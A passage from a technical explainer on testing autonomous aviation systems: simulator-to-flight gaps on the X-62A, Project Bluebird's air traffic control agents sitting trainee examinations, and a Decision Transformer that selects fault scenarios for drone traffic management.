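The reference data can also be wrong. *LARD 2.0* found that a public database of runway corners was usually off by a few metres. It also found that the same runway could have slightly different positions in different image sources, so the coordinates had to be corrected separately for each source. The table compares the twisted mount with a runway that the simulator draws 3 metres too far to one side.

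| Distance to the threshold | Sideways error from a 0.2-degree twist | Image shift from a runway 3 metres out of place |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 metres | 20.9 metres | 0.4 pixels |
| 3,000 metres | 10.5 metres | 0.9 pixels |
| 1,000 metres | 3.5 metres | 2.7 pixels |
| 280 metres | 1.0 metre | 9.5 pixels |

At 6,000 metres, the twist produces an error of almost half the width of a 45-metre runway. This does little harm if the system keeps updating its estimate, because the error shrinks as the aircraft approaches. If the camera lost sight of the runway at 1,000 metres and the guidance relied on the last estimate, the error would remain at about 3.5 metres.

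Engineers can tell the two faults apart by comparing the camera's estimates with an accurate satellite position throughout an approach. A twisted mount causes an error proportional to the distance from the runway, while a wrong recorded runway position causes a constant error of about 3 metres. One approach can be enough to find the fault, because the aircraft passes through the whole range of distances. If the mount has twisted, engineers can correct its angle in the software and fly the approach again to check that the error no longer grows with distance.

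### The X-62A: from simulator to dogfight

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The US military research agency DARPA used the jet in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, in which machine-learning agents fly mock dogfights. Unlike the landing networks, these agents control the aircraft directly.

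The main dangers were collisions with another aircraft or the ground and manoeuvres outside the aircraft's safe limits. The agents also had to stay within the assigned airspace and obey the training rules that apply to human pilots. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The system dates from the late 1990s, and the engineers left it unchanged when they added the agents.

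The tests moved from simulation to flight in steps.

1. The agents learned by flying billions of simulated engagements. In August 2020, one of them defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.
2. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added one, and moved to real flights only after simulations showed that the agents were routinely safe.
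3. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and a programme of its own. The aircraft was real but the opponents were simulated, so the agents could make mistakes in a dogfight without hitting anyone.
4. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements.

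In the final step, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which is unclear from the published accounts, they would have closed that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly react in that time, so preventing a collision would have depended on the automatic limits and on how the team had planned the manoeuvre.

DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). It could do this because the X-62A already had independent safeguards. A new aircraft without them would need the intermediate stage more.

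### Twenty-one flights and 100,000 changed lines

According to the official figures in Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* places the 21 flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports 21 flights, but places them all before the dogfights with a human opponent. The total is therefore well supported, but it is unclear whether it includes those dogfights.

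The published accounts contain much less detail about what changed. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and flew the new version the next morning. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's own programme, engineers used flight data to update the agents and flew them again within hours. These accounts establish that test findings led to changes, but none links a specific change to a specific finding. DARPA acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in the first flights but did not specify them. The one change with a clear cause, the rule against overloading the structure, was made before the agents first flew the aircraft.

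The number of changed lines is also a poor measure of how much the agents improved. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network without altering any code, and thousands of changed lines can come from renaming a common variable, which doesn't affect behaviour.

Kohler writes that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, and TWZ reports no violations of the training rules. Neither account gives the number of automatic safety trips. That number would be more informative, because each trip occurs when an agent takes the aircraft close to a limit, and engineers could check whether the simulator had predicted it. The results of the first dogfights are classified.

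The safe record reflects the safeguards as well as the agents. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", by which he meant no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. That is a good way to test an unproven agent, but the flights do not show how safe the agent would be without the safety trips and the pilots.

### A load limit that the aircraft exceeded

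A later set of X-62A flights provides a documented gap between model and aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested Guardrails, a conventional program that keeps an aircraft within chosen limits. The program predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, and works out how much safety margin would be left. As the margin shrinks, it mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands:

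command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The pilot has full control when λ is 0 and none when it is 1. This is gentler than a safety trip, which takes control away all at once.

The researchers flew 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft between the two altitudes, and λ stayed below 1. Guardrails also turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

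The 4 g load limit held less exactly. In the researchers' model, the load moves smoothly towards the commanded value and never passes it, so they expected capping the command at 4 g to keep the load within the limit. In flight, the measured load briefly exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. But their model already included a simple delay of this kind, which cannot cause an overshoot by itself, so the real response probably included something the model left out.

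Suppose the load behaves like a damped spring with a damping ratio of 0.7. A sudden command from 1 g to 4 g would overshoot by about 5% of the change, reaching 4.14 g. Capping the command at 3.8 g would keep the peak at about 3.9 g. Engineers could put the better model into the simulator, choose a cap and repeat the hard pull in flight to see whether the load stayed below 4 g.

The researchers also intend Guardrails to supervise AI agents, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot. An agent might give commands that a pilot would not, such as rapid switches between left and right, so Guardrails would need separate tests with an agent in control.

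### Flights in 2026

Lockheed Martin has since tested its own agent on the X-62A, in a missile-evasion project called Have Remy. The Aviationist (2026) reports that test pilot students flew more than 100 test points. Monitoring software compared the agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation, and engineers used the flight results to update the agent within hours. Lockheed says the agent transferred well from simulation to flight, but its announcement doesn't include measurements of how closely the two matched.

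In April, agents used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft, making 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). This is a harder test than intercepting a simulated opponent whose exact position the computer knows, because a sensor can lose its target or misjudge its direction. The reports do not say how many intercepts the agents attempted, so the success rate cannot be calculated from them. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports that engineers at the same time tested stricter safety constraints meant to stop agents from exceeding limits set by their operators.

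The work has also spread beyond the X-62A. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified standard F-16 in Florida, with a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test agents in multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range.

### What a few dozen flights can establish

Even if all 21 ACE flights were free of failures, the bound for failure-free trials would allow a failure rate of up to about 13% per flight. The bound also assumes that the system stayed the same, but four organisations supplied agents for the first flights and engineers reprogrammed them almost daily. For the Florida system, 18 approaches without a failure would give a bound of about 15% per approach, but the system did have some failures.

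A few dozen flights are much better at showing that a simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulator predicts that a landing system's sideways error at 280 metres averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If that is correct, the errors are normally distributed and the approaches are independent, then 18 flights should usually give

- an average error within about 0.9 metres of zero, and
- a standard deviation between about 1.3 and 2.7 metres.

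Each range should be correct 95% of the time. If the standard deviation in the flights is 4 metres, the simulator understates the spread, and the failure rates that engineers have calculated with it are too low.

Smaller differences can escape notice and still matter. If the true standard deviation is 2.4 metres, 18 flights will usually give a result inside the expected range, so the simulator will seem accurate. But errors of more than 10 metres would occur in roughly 1 in 32,000 approaches, about 50 times as often as the predicted 1 in 1.7 million. Flight tests therefore support predictions about ordinary errors much more strongly than predictions about rare, large ones.

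Agreement between simulator and flight results is also evidence only for conditions similar to those flown. Tests at 20,000 feet provide little evidence of how an agent would behave near the ground, and a match in clear weather does not show that the simulator renders glare correctly. Since flights are scarce, it makes sense to use them for conditions where the simulator's accuracy is most in doubt and a pilot can still take over safely, such as a low sun at 1,000 metres from the runway.

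Engineers need to keep the flights they use to tune a simulator separate from those they use to check it, just as they separate training data from test data. This is easy to neglect in a programme that updates its agents and simulations within hours of landing.

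## Air traffic control agents in a trainee controller's examination

The systems in the earlier cases each handled a single aircraft, and testers could usually tell whether a run had failed. Failure is harder to define in air traffic control, because a controller handles many aircraft at once and two good controllers may deal with the same traffic differently. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, addressed this by giving two AI agents the simulator examinations that trainee controllers take.

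The partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the examinations and the results in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They argue that fifty years of research has produced little automation partly because academics simplify the task to suit their methods. Controllers have tools that predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but they still decide themselves what each aircraft should do.

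Neither agent is a trained neural network. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and discussing its practice runs with instructors. One set keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and reduces the time they spend below cruising height.

Falcon uses evolutionary optimisation to look for plans that are safe, bring every aircraft to its agreed exit and are as efficient as possible. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints, each with a height. It generates a batch of random variations on the plans, scores them, and shifts the next batch towards the best, much as cross-entropy sampling did in the TaxiNet tests.

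### From a regulation to three examinations

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course called Area Basic. They attend lessons and control simulated traffic in Medway, a fictional sector (a block of airspace that one controller manages). They give instructions by voice to a person who plays the pilots.

The researchers adapted this course for software and called the result Machine Basic Training. They can trace what it tests back to the law in four steps.

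1. UK Regulation 2015/340 sets the legal requirements for training controllers.
2. A document from the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, adds detail and groups the objectives by type of control.
3. An internal NATS index links each objective to the lesson or test that covers it. A practical test can measure 39 of them. Others, such as knowledge of aviation law, belong in written and oral examinations.
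4. In 15 workshops, working controllers and instructors broke the practical objectives down into more specific criteria and decided which ones should apply to an agent.

NATS training specialists wrote the scenarios by hand. The agents can run about 30 practice exercises of increasing difficulty as often as their developers like. The researchers withhold three 30-minute examinations, just as the college withholds them from trainees.

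Each conflict in the exercises is designed to teach or test core skills, but the exercises are less suited to finding rare failures. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, write that a comprehensive safety evaluation would also include abnormal events such as radio failures and aircraft entering the airspace without permission.

Instructors grade the agents on four competencies.

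| Competency | What the instructor looks for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay far enough apart, and would do so even without further instructions |
| Controlling | Headings are accurate, climbs and descents come in good time, and instructions suit what each aircraft can do |
| Planning | The candidate finds conflicts early and prepares for traffic that has yet to arrive |
| Coordination | Each aircraft leaves the sector at the place and height agreed with the next one |

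The college also grades trainees on communication and on human factors, such as how they recover from mistakes. The researchers left both out, along with several parts of the other competencies. For example, the agents do not negotiate with neighbouring sectors, because the exercise fixes the exit agreements in advance.

Some of these omissions make the task easier in ways that affect safety. An agent sends its instructions as text and can send several at once, but a human controller can speak to only one pilot at a time. If each exchange takes 10 seconds, the fourth pilot in a queue waits 30 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get 7.5 nautical miles closer. A satisfactory grade is therefore weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a trainee.

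An instructor watches each examination, writes a report and grades each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then uses the three reports together to decide whether each competency is satisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor will usually overlook a small isolated error but not a repeated one.

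### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

On the Basic course, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft lose separation if they are closer than both limits. Trainees also learn to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more.

Suppose aircraft A is flying east, level at 30,000 feet. Aircraft B is flying north at 24,000 feet and needs to climb to 34,000. Both are travelling at 450 knots (7.5 nautical miles a minute) and are 45 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross. After t minutes, they are √2 × (45 − 7.5t) nautical miles apart, so they come within 5 nautical miles of each other after about 5.5 minutes. By then, B must either have reached 31,000 feet or still be no higher than 29,000.

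The controller could tell B to climb straight to 34,000 feet. The outcome then depends on how B climbs.

| B's climb | B's height after 5.5 minutes | Height above A | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet per minute, starting at once | 34,000 feet | 4,000 feet | Maintained |
| 1,500 feet per minute, starting a minute late | About 30,800 feet | 800 feet | Lost |
| 1,200 feet per minute, starting at once | About 30,600 feet | 600 feet | Lost |

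If aircraft B climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, a program that counts losses of separation will find none. But the controller has not ensured separation, because the plan works only if B averages at least 1,270 feet per minute. The controller could step in after noticing a slow climb, but might be busy with other aircraft.

To ensure separation, the controller first tells B to climb to 29,000 feet. Without further instruction, B levels off there and passes 1,000 feet below A, however fast it climbed. Once they have safely passed each other, the controller can send B up to 34,000 feet. B spends about four minutes in level flight at a less efficient height. Alternatively, the controller could turn A to pass well behind B, so B can climb without stopping.

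Real aircraft vary enough for this to matter. Pepper and colleagues tested predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s, because descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. Their model's predicted descent rate was off by an average of 566 feet per minute, and the industry's standard model was off by 1,009. In the example, separation is lost if B's climb rate falls more than about 730 feet per minute below the expected 2,000.

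### Checking the graders and the simulator

Expert grades are useful only if different experts give similar ones. To measure agreement, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven college instructors grade each one independently.

They report two measures of agreement. Spearman's rho compares two instructors at a time. It is 1 if both put the runs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, and the average over pairs of instructors was 0.59. Kendall's W measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was 0.64. The two figures are close to being one result. If m instructors rank the same runs without ties, then

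mean rho = (mW − 1)/(m − 1),

which gives 0.58 for seven instructors and a W of 0.64.

When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, agreement between instructors was always clearly lower, so chance does not explain it. The instructors also graded agents about as consistently as trainees. They might have disagreed more about agents, because an agent may solve a problem in a way that no trainee would.

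Still, 0.59 is only moderate agreement, and in the examinations themselves one instructor observes each run. If 0.59 is taken as the reliability of a single grade, the usual formula for averaging puts the reliability of seven instructors' average at

7 × 0.59 / (1 + 6 × 0.59) ≈ 0.91.

More graders per run would therefore make the results considerably more dependable. The assessor reviews all three reports, which helps, but relies on what the instructors wrote down.

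The second check tested whether Bluebird's digital twin, in which the agents controlled traffic, matched the college's own simulator. The twin is a simulation of the airspace built from operational data. For the examinations, it has to match the college's simulator closely enough that the same conflicts occur in both. The researchers replayed the instructions from recorded trainee runs in the twin, at the same times, and compared the aircraft's paths.

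| Examination | Trainee runs compared | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

Instructors suggested the limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, which are half of the separation minima. If two aircraft had the largest permitted errors in opposite directions, a safe crossing could become a loss of separation. The average errors were much smaller than the limits, and the researchers checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits did not change the conflicts. Pepper and colleagues made a similar comparison for the 31 practice exercises and found that the average errors in all of them were well within the same limits.

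This evidence supports treating the twin as a copy of the college simulator, but it does not establish how well the twin represents real traffic. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence the twin would need for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim to have assembled it.

### What failed in January and what had changed by August

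Both agents took the examinations in January 2025 and failed. Hawk took them again in August after its developers revised its rules. Carvell and colleagues report no second attempt by Falcon.

| Agent and date | Competencies graded satisfactory | Competencies graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
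| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The assessor's comments explain Hawk's January grades. Across two of the three examinations, three aircraft did not reach the required height for leaving the sector. One missed by so much that it involved two other sectors, and Hawk did not try to have it circle while it descended. The assessor noted that Hawk seemed to know about conflicts and made short-term plans for them, but did not always consider the wider traffic.

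In response to both criticisms, the developers made Hawk give higher priority to reaching exit heights efficiently. They also changed its logic to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, so that they could climb or descend when needed. In August, every aircraft in all three examinations left at its agreed height, and the assessor saw Hawk detect conflicts early and position aircraft in advance to resolve them.

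These tests show how failures led to corrections more clearly than the X-62A flights do, because each change has a stated reason and a later result. The coordination result is more secure than the planning result because anyone can check whether an aircraft reached its height. The planning grade depends on an instructor's impression, and the study does not report concealing from the instructors that Hawk had been revised.

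Falcon's grades show how much an optimiser's performance depends on what its developers ask it to do. They had required every plan to satisfy the exit conditions, and Falcon scored perfectly on coordination. It did worse than Hawk on controlling because it used highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches.

Neither agent lost separation in any examination that the assessor's comments cover, but the assessor found that Falcon had failed to ensure safety in several situations. This may be because an efficient plan tends to use up any margin that the constraints allow. For example, if predicted paths must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart, the shortest route may pass 5.1 nautical miles from another aircraft's path.

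The assessor noted that Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. Hawk appears to have given the headings that made the clearance safe only after issuing it. Carvell and colleagues quote the assessor's comment after describing the August results but do not say which round it refers to, so we cannot tell whether Hawk's safety had improved, although it was still unsatisfactory.

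### Whether Hawk took the same examinations twice

The second test is stronger evidence if it used new scenarios. Carvell and colleagues call the examinations "a hidden test set", but they do not explicitly say whether Hawk took the same examinations in August as in January.

The August round probably used the same three examinations as the other round. The study refers to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents" and checks the simulator's accuracy for only three. If the August examinations had been different, there should have been six to check.

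In that case, the examinations were hidden only the first time. Before August, the developers had received detailed reports on what Hawk did wrong in each one. Those reports could have affected the results even if the developers wrote no rules for particular aircraft. For instance, they could have chosen how early Hawk should start a descent because that timing would have corrected the three missed exits, though it might be wrong for a different set of aircraft. The ACAS X developers faced this problem when they tuned their system and measured its improvement on the same recorded encounters.

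Some of the improvement would plausibly carry over to new traffic, because the published changes are general and a set of handwritten rules has far less capacity to memorise a test than a large neural network does. The failure on safety also suggests that the developers had not simply fitted Hawk to the examinations. But a fourth, unseen examination would provide much better evidence of how much of the gain was real. The January and August versions of Hawk should both take it, with instructors who do not know which is which.

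### Expert judgement against numerical scores

Carvell and colleagues argue that numbers alone cannot capture good air traffic control, so testing agents requires human judgement. Pepper and colleagues go further and call automated methods insufficient by themselves, including the scenario generation that developers of self-driving cars use. They argue that such methods miss the judgements that trained controllers make about a situation.

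The safety grades are the best support for this argument. A score based only on losses of separation would have given both agents full marks, but the instructors found repeated failures to ensure separation. The instructors also explained their grades, so the developers knew what to change. The developers might have learned from a poor fuel score that Hawk was inefficient, but not that it was planning too late.

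However, a program could measure some of what the instructors noticed. After each instruction, it could assume that the controller says nothing more, simulate many possible futures with different climb rates and delays, and count how many end in a loss of separation. In the crossing example, suppose B's climb rate averages 2,000 feet per minute with a standard deviation of 500, an invented figure. Clearing B straight to 34,000 feet would then lead to a loss of separation in about 7% of the futures, and clearing it to 29,000 feet in none. Pepper and colleagues already list "assured-safety indicators" among the twin's metrics but do not report scores for Hawk or Falcon.

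Experts would still need to decide how much risk such a measure should accept and when caution becomes excessive. An agent that keeps every pair of aircraft 50 miles apart would score perfectly but move very little traffic. Carvell and colleagues plan to develop numerical measures by training agents on a proposed measure and asking experts whether the agents then control traffic well. This seems a better use of scarce instructors than having them grade every version of every agent.

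Instructors' time is the main resource the method requires. Seven instructors who each watch 19 half-hour runs spend more than 66 hours in total before writing anything. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so one copy could run more than 3,000 hours of traffic in that time.

The agent must also work in real time because a person is watching. NATS researcher Richard Cannon describes the first trial in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview in the magazine of CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade body. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up during the examination. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes the failure to a lack of processing power and says the underlying method was sound, so the team planned to speed up the code and enter the agent again.

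Cannon does not name the agent. Falcon seems more likely, because optimising many flight plans takes far more computing than following rules. But he also says that the agent had trouble with teamwork, and Falcon did well on coordination. Either way, the limit is fair, because the agent would eventually have to control live traffic. The team could test his diagnosis by giving the agent unlimited time on the same traffic and seeing whether its planning improved.

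The sample is also very small, with three examinations covering only an hour and a half of traffic. Even if this were a random sample of a controller's work, 90 minutes without a loss of separation would rule out only a rate above about two per hour (3 divided by 1.5). The examinations can show that an agent lacks a basic skill, as they did here, but estimating how often it would fail in service would require mass simulation of the kind the ACAS X developers used. Human trainees take this course as a first stage, then go through further training and tests before they control real aircraft.

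### Results since the August trial

Pepper and colleagues report that Project Bluebird had five mature agents by January 2026, including some that use reinforcement learning. They give examination results only for Hawk and Falcon, and describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. Another agent, the subject of *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), is due to take the examinations when it is ready.

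In the most recent study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked working controllers to think aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon manage simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft the agent was taking into account. It also showed complete plans for Falcon but not for Hawk, which does not plan beyond its next instruction.

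The controllers found Hawk easier to follow, but they often disagreed with it. In one case, Hawk was guarding against an aircraft catching up with another that was 12 knots slower, a difference one controller called "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft needs 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own route, and the controllers could not work out why.

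The controllers liked seeing Falcon's plans but found them a lot to take in. They often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling, and one said they trusted an agent less each time it repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe and easy to understand without earning controllers' trust.

These findings are preliminary, and the study omits the number of controllers and the version of Hawk they watched. Still, the findings show a risk in correcting the safety failures. Hawk could ensure separation more reliably simply by treating more aircraft as threats, but the controllers already faulted it for doing this. A future examination would have to show that Hawk's safety grade had improved without its controlling grade falling.

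The project has also planned a trial with live traffic for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta describe in the magazine Aerospace America. An agent would receive real-time data from the London Area Control Centre but give instructions only to virtual aircraft in the digital twin, and the researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. This would expose the agent to traffic that nobody has designed or selected, at no risk to real flights. But once the agent gives an instruction that the human controller did not, the virtual traffic starts to differ from the real traffic, so the agent and the controller are no longer solving the same problem. No results from the trial appear to have been published.

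NATS cannot publish the college's exercises, so Project Bluebird has released an open-source digital twin, *BluebirdATC*, which other researchers can use to test their own agents. The project is also using it to run a competition for air traffic control agents. Carvell and colleagues intend to provide automatically generated test scenarios with an open airspace sector. Developers could then give an agent a new examination after each revision, although qualified instructors would still have to grade it.

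## Drone traffic management: fault scenarios chosen by a learned model

In Project Bluebird, training specialists wrote the scenarios by hand. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan, instead trained a neural network to choose the disturbances in a test. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, they tested a platform that manages delivery drones. They do not say whether the platform, as well as the tester, contains a learned component.

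### A platform that recovers by itself

An unmanned traffic management (UTM) system coordinates many drones without a human controller directing each one. This one runs on central servers. It receives each drone's position, speed and mission status, assigns routes and checks for conflicts.

The American model is less centralised. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes a distributed network in which drone operators and service providers share data and each operator is responsible for its own flights. Testing one central platform would not reveal faults in how two providers exchange data.

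Suppose a gust delays drone A, so that it will reach a crossing point at the same moment as drone B. The platform detects the conflict and slows B down, and both drones deliver their parcels. Tang and colleagues call this ability self-healing. It prevents most accidents, so the platform's records contain very few failures to learn from.

Waiting for failures in service would take too long. *Meituan's Drone Delivery Infrastructure Goes Into Commercial Service* (Lu, 2026) reports that Meituan's drones had completed just over 780,000 orders by the end of 2025. If each order took one flight and a fault caused a crash once in a million flights, there would be a 46% chance that the fault had not caused a single crash by then.

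### What counts as a scenario

Tang and colleagues define a scenario as a slice of a run, consisting of the system's states and the disturbances that the tester injected:

scenario = (sₖ, aₖ), (sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁), …, up to the end of the slice.

The state s covers every drone's position, speed, acceleration, battery level and destination, along with the weather, obstacles and airspace restrictions. The action a specifies one drone and one disturbance. A scenario records a single run, so it is close to what earlier sections call a concrete scenario.

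The tester can inject three kinds of disturbance: a strong wind, an obstacle on the drone's route, or a temporary loss of its network connection. Each has its own settings, such as the wind's speed and direction. Three drones give nine possible pairs of drone and disturbance at each step, and 36 drones, the most in any training region, give 108. The tester can also wait until the platform is already busy.

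The study leaves out faults inside the drones. *RflyUT-Sim* (2025), another simulator for testing drone traffic management, can also inject motor failures and broken propellers.

### How a Decision Transformer proposes a disturbance

Machine learning had already helped testers to choose faults for self-driving cars. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Tang and colleagues use a newer method, the Decision Transformer, which treats choosing an action as a prediction problem, much as a language model predicts the next word. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced it in this form:

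1. Collect past runs, with the state, action and reward at every step.
2. At each step, add up the rewards from then until the end of the run. This total is the return-to-go.
3. Train the model to predict the action from the state, the return-to-go and the steps before.
4. To use the model, give it the return-to-go you want. It predicts the action that usually accompanied such a return in the past.
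5. After each action, subtract the reward received from the target and repeat.

The model can do better than the runs it learned from. Chen and colleagues trained such a model on random walks through a network of points, and it found the shortest routes when they asked for the highest return. This makes the method attractive for drone testing, where nobody has a set of expertly designed failures for the model to imitate.

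In the drone study, a high reward means danger. The reward at each step is a weighted sum,

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … ,

whose parts measure such things as collision risk, failed missions and instability. Tang and colleagues do not publish the weights. For an invented example with three drones, suppose that collision risk has a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each. A step that scores 0.9 for collision risk, 0.2 for failed missions and 0.1 for instability then earns 0.54 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.6.

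Two past runs might look like this:

| Step | First run | Reward | Return-to-go | Second run | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wind on A | 0.1 | 1.0 | Wind on A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | B loses its connection | 0.3 | 0.9 | Obstacle near C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the first run, the wind delayed A, and B never received the order to slow down, so the two nearly collided. From these runs the model learns that, after wind hits A, cutting B's connection is associated with a high return-to-go and placing an obstacle near C with a low one. If a tester asks for a return-to-go of 0.9, the model should propose cutting B's connection.

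Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = −log p(action | states so far, return-to-go) − log p(return-to-go | states so far).

The first part is large when the model assigned a low probability to the disturbance the past tester chose. The second is large when the model failed to predict how much danger followed. Tang and colleagues include the second part so that the model also learns how the platform behaves.

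They are unclear about how the model uses this prediction during a test. In their explanation of the method, a tester steers the model with a desired return, as Chen and colleagues do. But in their step-by-step procedure, the model predicts the return-to-go itself and then chooses a disturbance to match. This could make the search favor much milder scenarios. If nine out of ten past runs resembled the second run above, the average return-to-go at step 2 would be 0.18, and a model that aimed for 0.18 would usually put an obstacle near C.

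*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) also showed that a Decision Transformer can copy actions that succeeded only by luck. In the paper's gambling example, one option always pays 1. A model asked for a return of 1 still gambles a third of the time, because some gambles in its data also paid 1, and its average return is −0.17. More data does not help. In the drone tests, if a chance gust caused a near miss just after a tester disturbed an unrelated drone, the model might learn to repeat that useless disturbance. This would waste test time but would not create false failures, because the simulator still runs every proposal.

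### The action sampler

The model's proposals go through a second program, the action sampler, before they reach the platform.

1. It compares recent disturbances with a mix of drones and disturbances that experts have chosen, and raises the scores of those the model has neglected.
2. It keeps only the proposals with the highest scores.
3. It removes any that are impossible or that the testers do not allow, such as an obstacle in front of a drone that has already landed.
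4. It picks one of the rest at random, with equal chances.

The first step is there because the training data come from ordinary stress tests, in which testers favoured some disturbances over others. The last step discards part of what the model has learned. If cutting B's connection scores 50% and wind on C scores 10%, both are equally likely to be chosen once they pass the filter.

### The 700-hour test

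Tang and colleagues trained two versions of the model, with 1.2 billion and 2 billion parameters, on stress tests from seven regions. They then tested both in two regions not in the training data, a rural one with 29 drones and an urban one with 16. The simulator combines a physics engine with real flight control systems.

The two baselines were expert-guided testing and a smoke test, which is a basic check that engineers run on each new version of the software.

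| Measure | Larger model | Smaller model | Expert-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it injected a disturbance when called (rural, urban) | 20.0%, 31.5% | 55.3%, 38.3% | 72.0%, 83.3% |
| Disturbances followed by a sharp rise in risk | 10.8%, 4.9% | 6.7%, 4.2% | 3.6%, 1.7% |
| Disturbances during high risk that then stayed high | 29.7%, 64.1% | 4.0%, 4.5% | 4.1%, 3.9% |
| High-risk scenarios per million flights | 50.5 | 17.6 | 5.8 |
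| Distinct faults per million flights | 7.6 | 2.2 | Below 1.0 |

The smoke test also found fewer than one fault per million flights. A sharp rise in risk means the return-to-go exceeded the total for the preceding period by more than 0.4, and high risk means both were above 0.4.

The researchers claim an eightfold improvement in finding vulnerabilities, which matches the ratio of high-risk scenarios (50.5/5.8 ≈ 8.7). High-risk scenarios are those that could threaten safety, but the researchers do not give the threshold for counting one. The last row of the table is closer to what engineers need, since it counts separate bugs that could lead to severe failures.

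The precision of these rates is hard to judge because the study does not report how many flights were simulated or how many faults were found. If all 45 drones made back-to-back ten-minute flights, they would complete 189,000 flights in 700 hours, and a rate of 7.6 per million would mean one or two faults. The researchers may well have run many simulations at once or faster than real time. If each method had flown a million flights, with independent scenarios, the 95% interval for the eightfold gain would be about 4 to 21. The larger model would still be clearly better than the experts, but by an uncertain amount.

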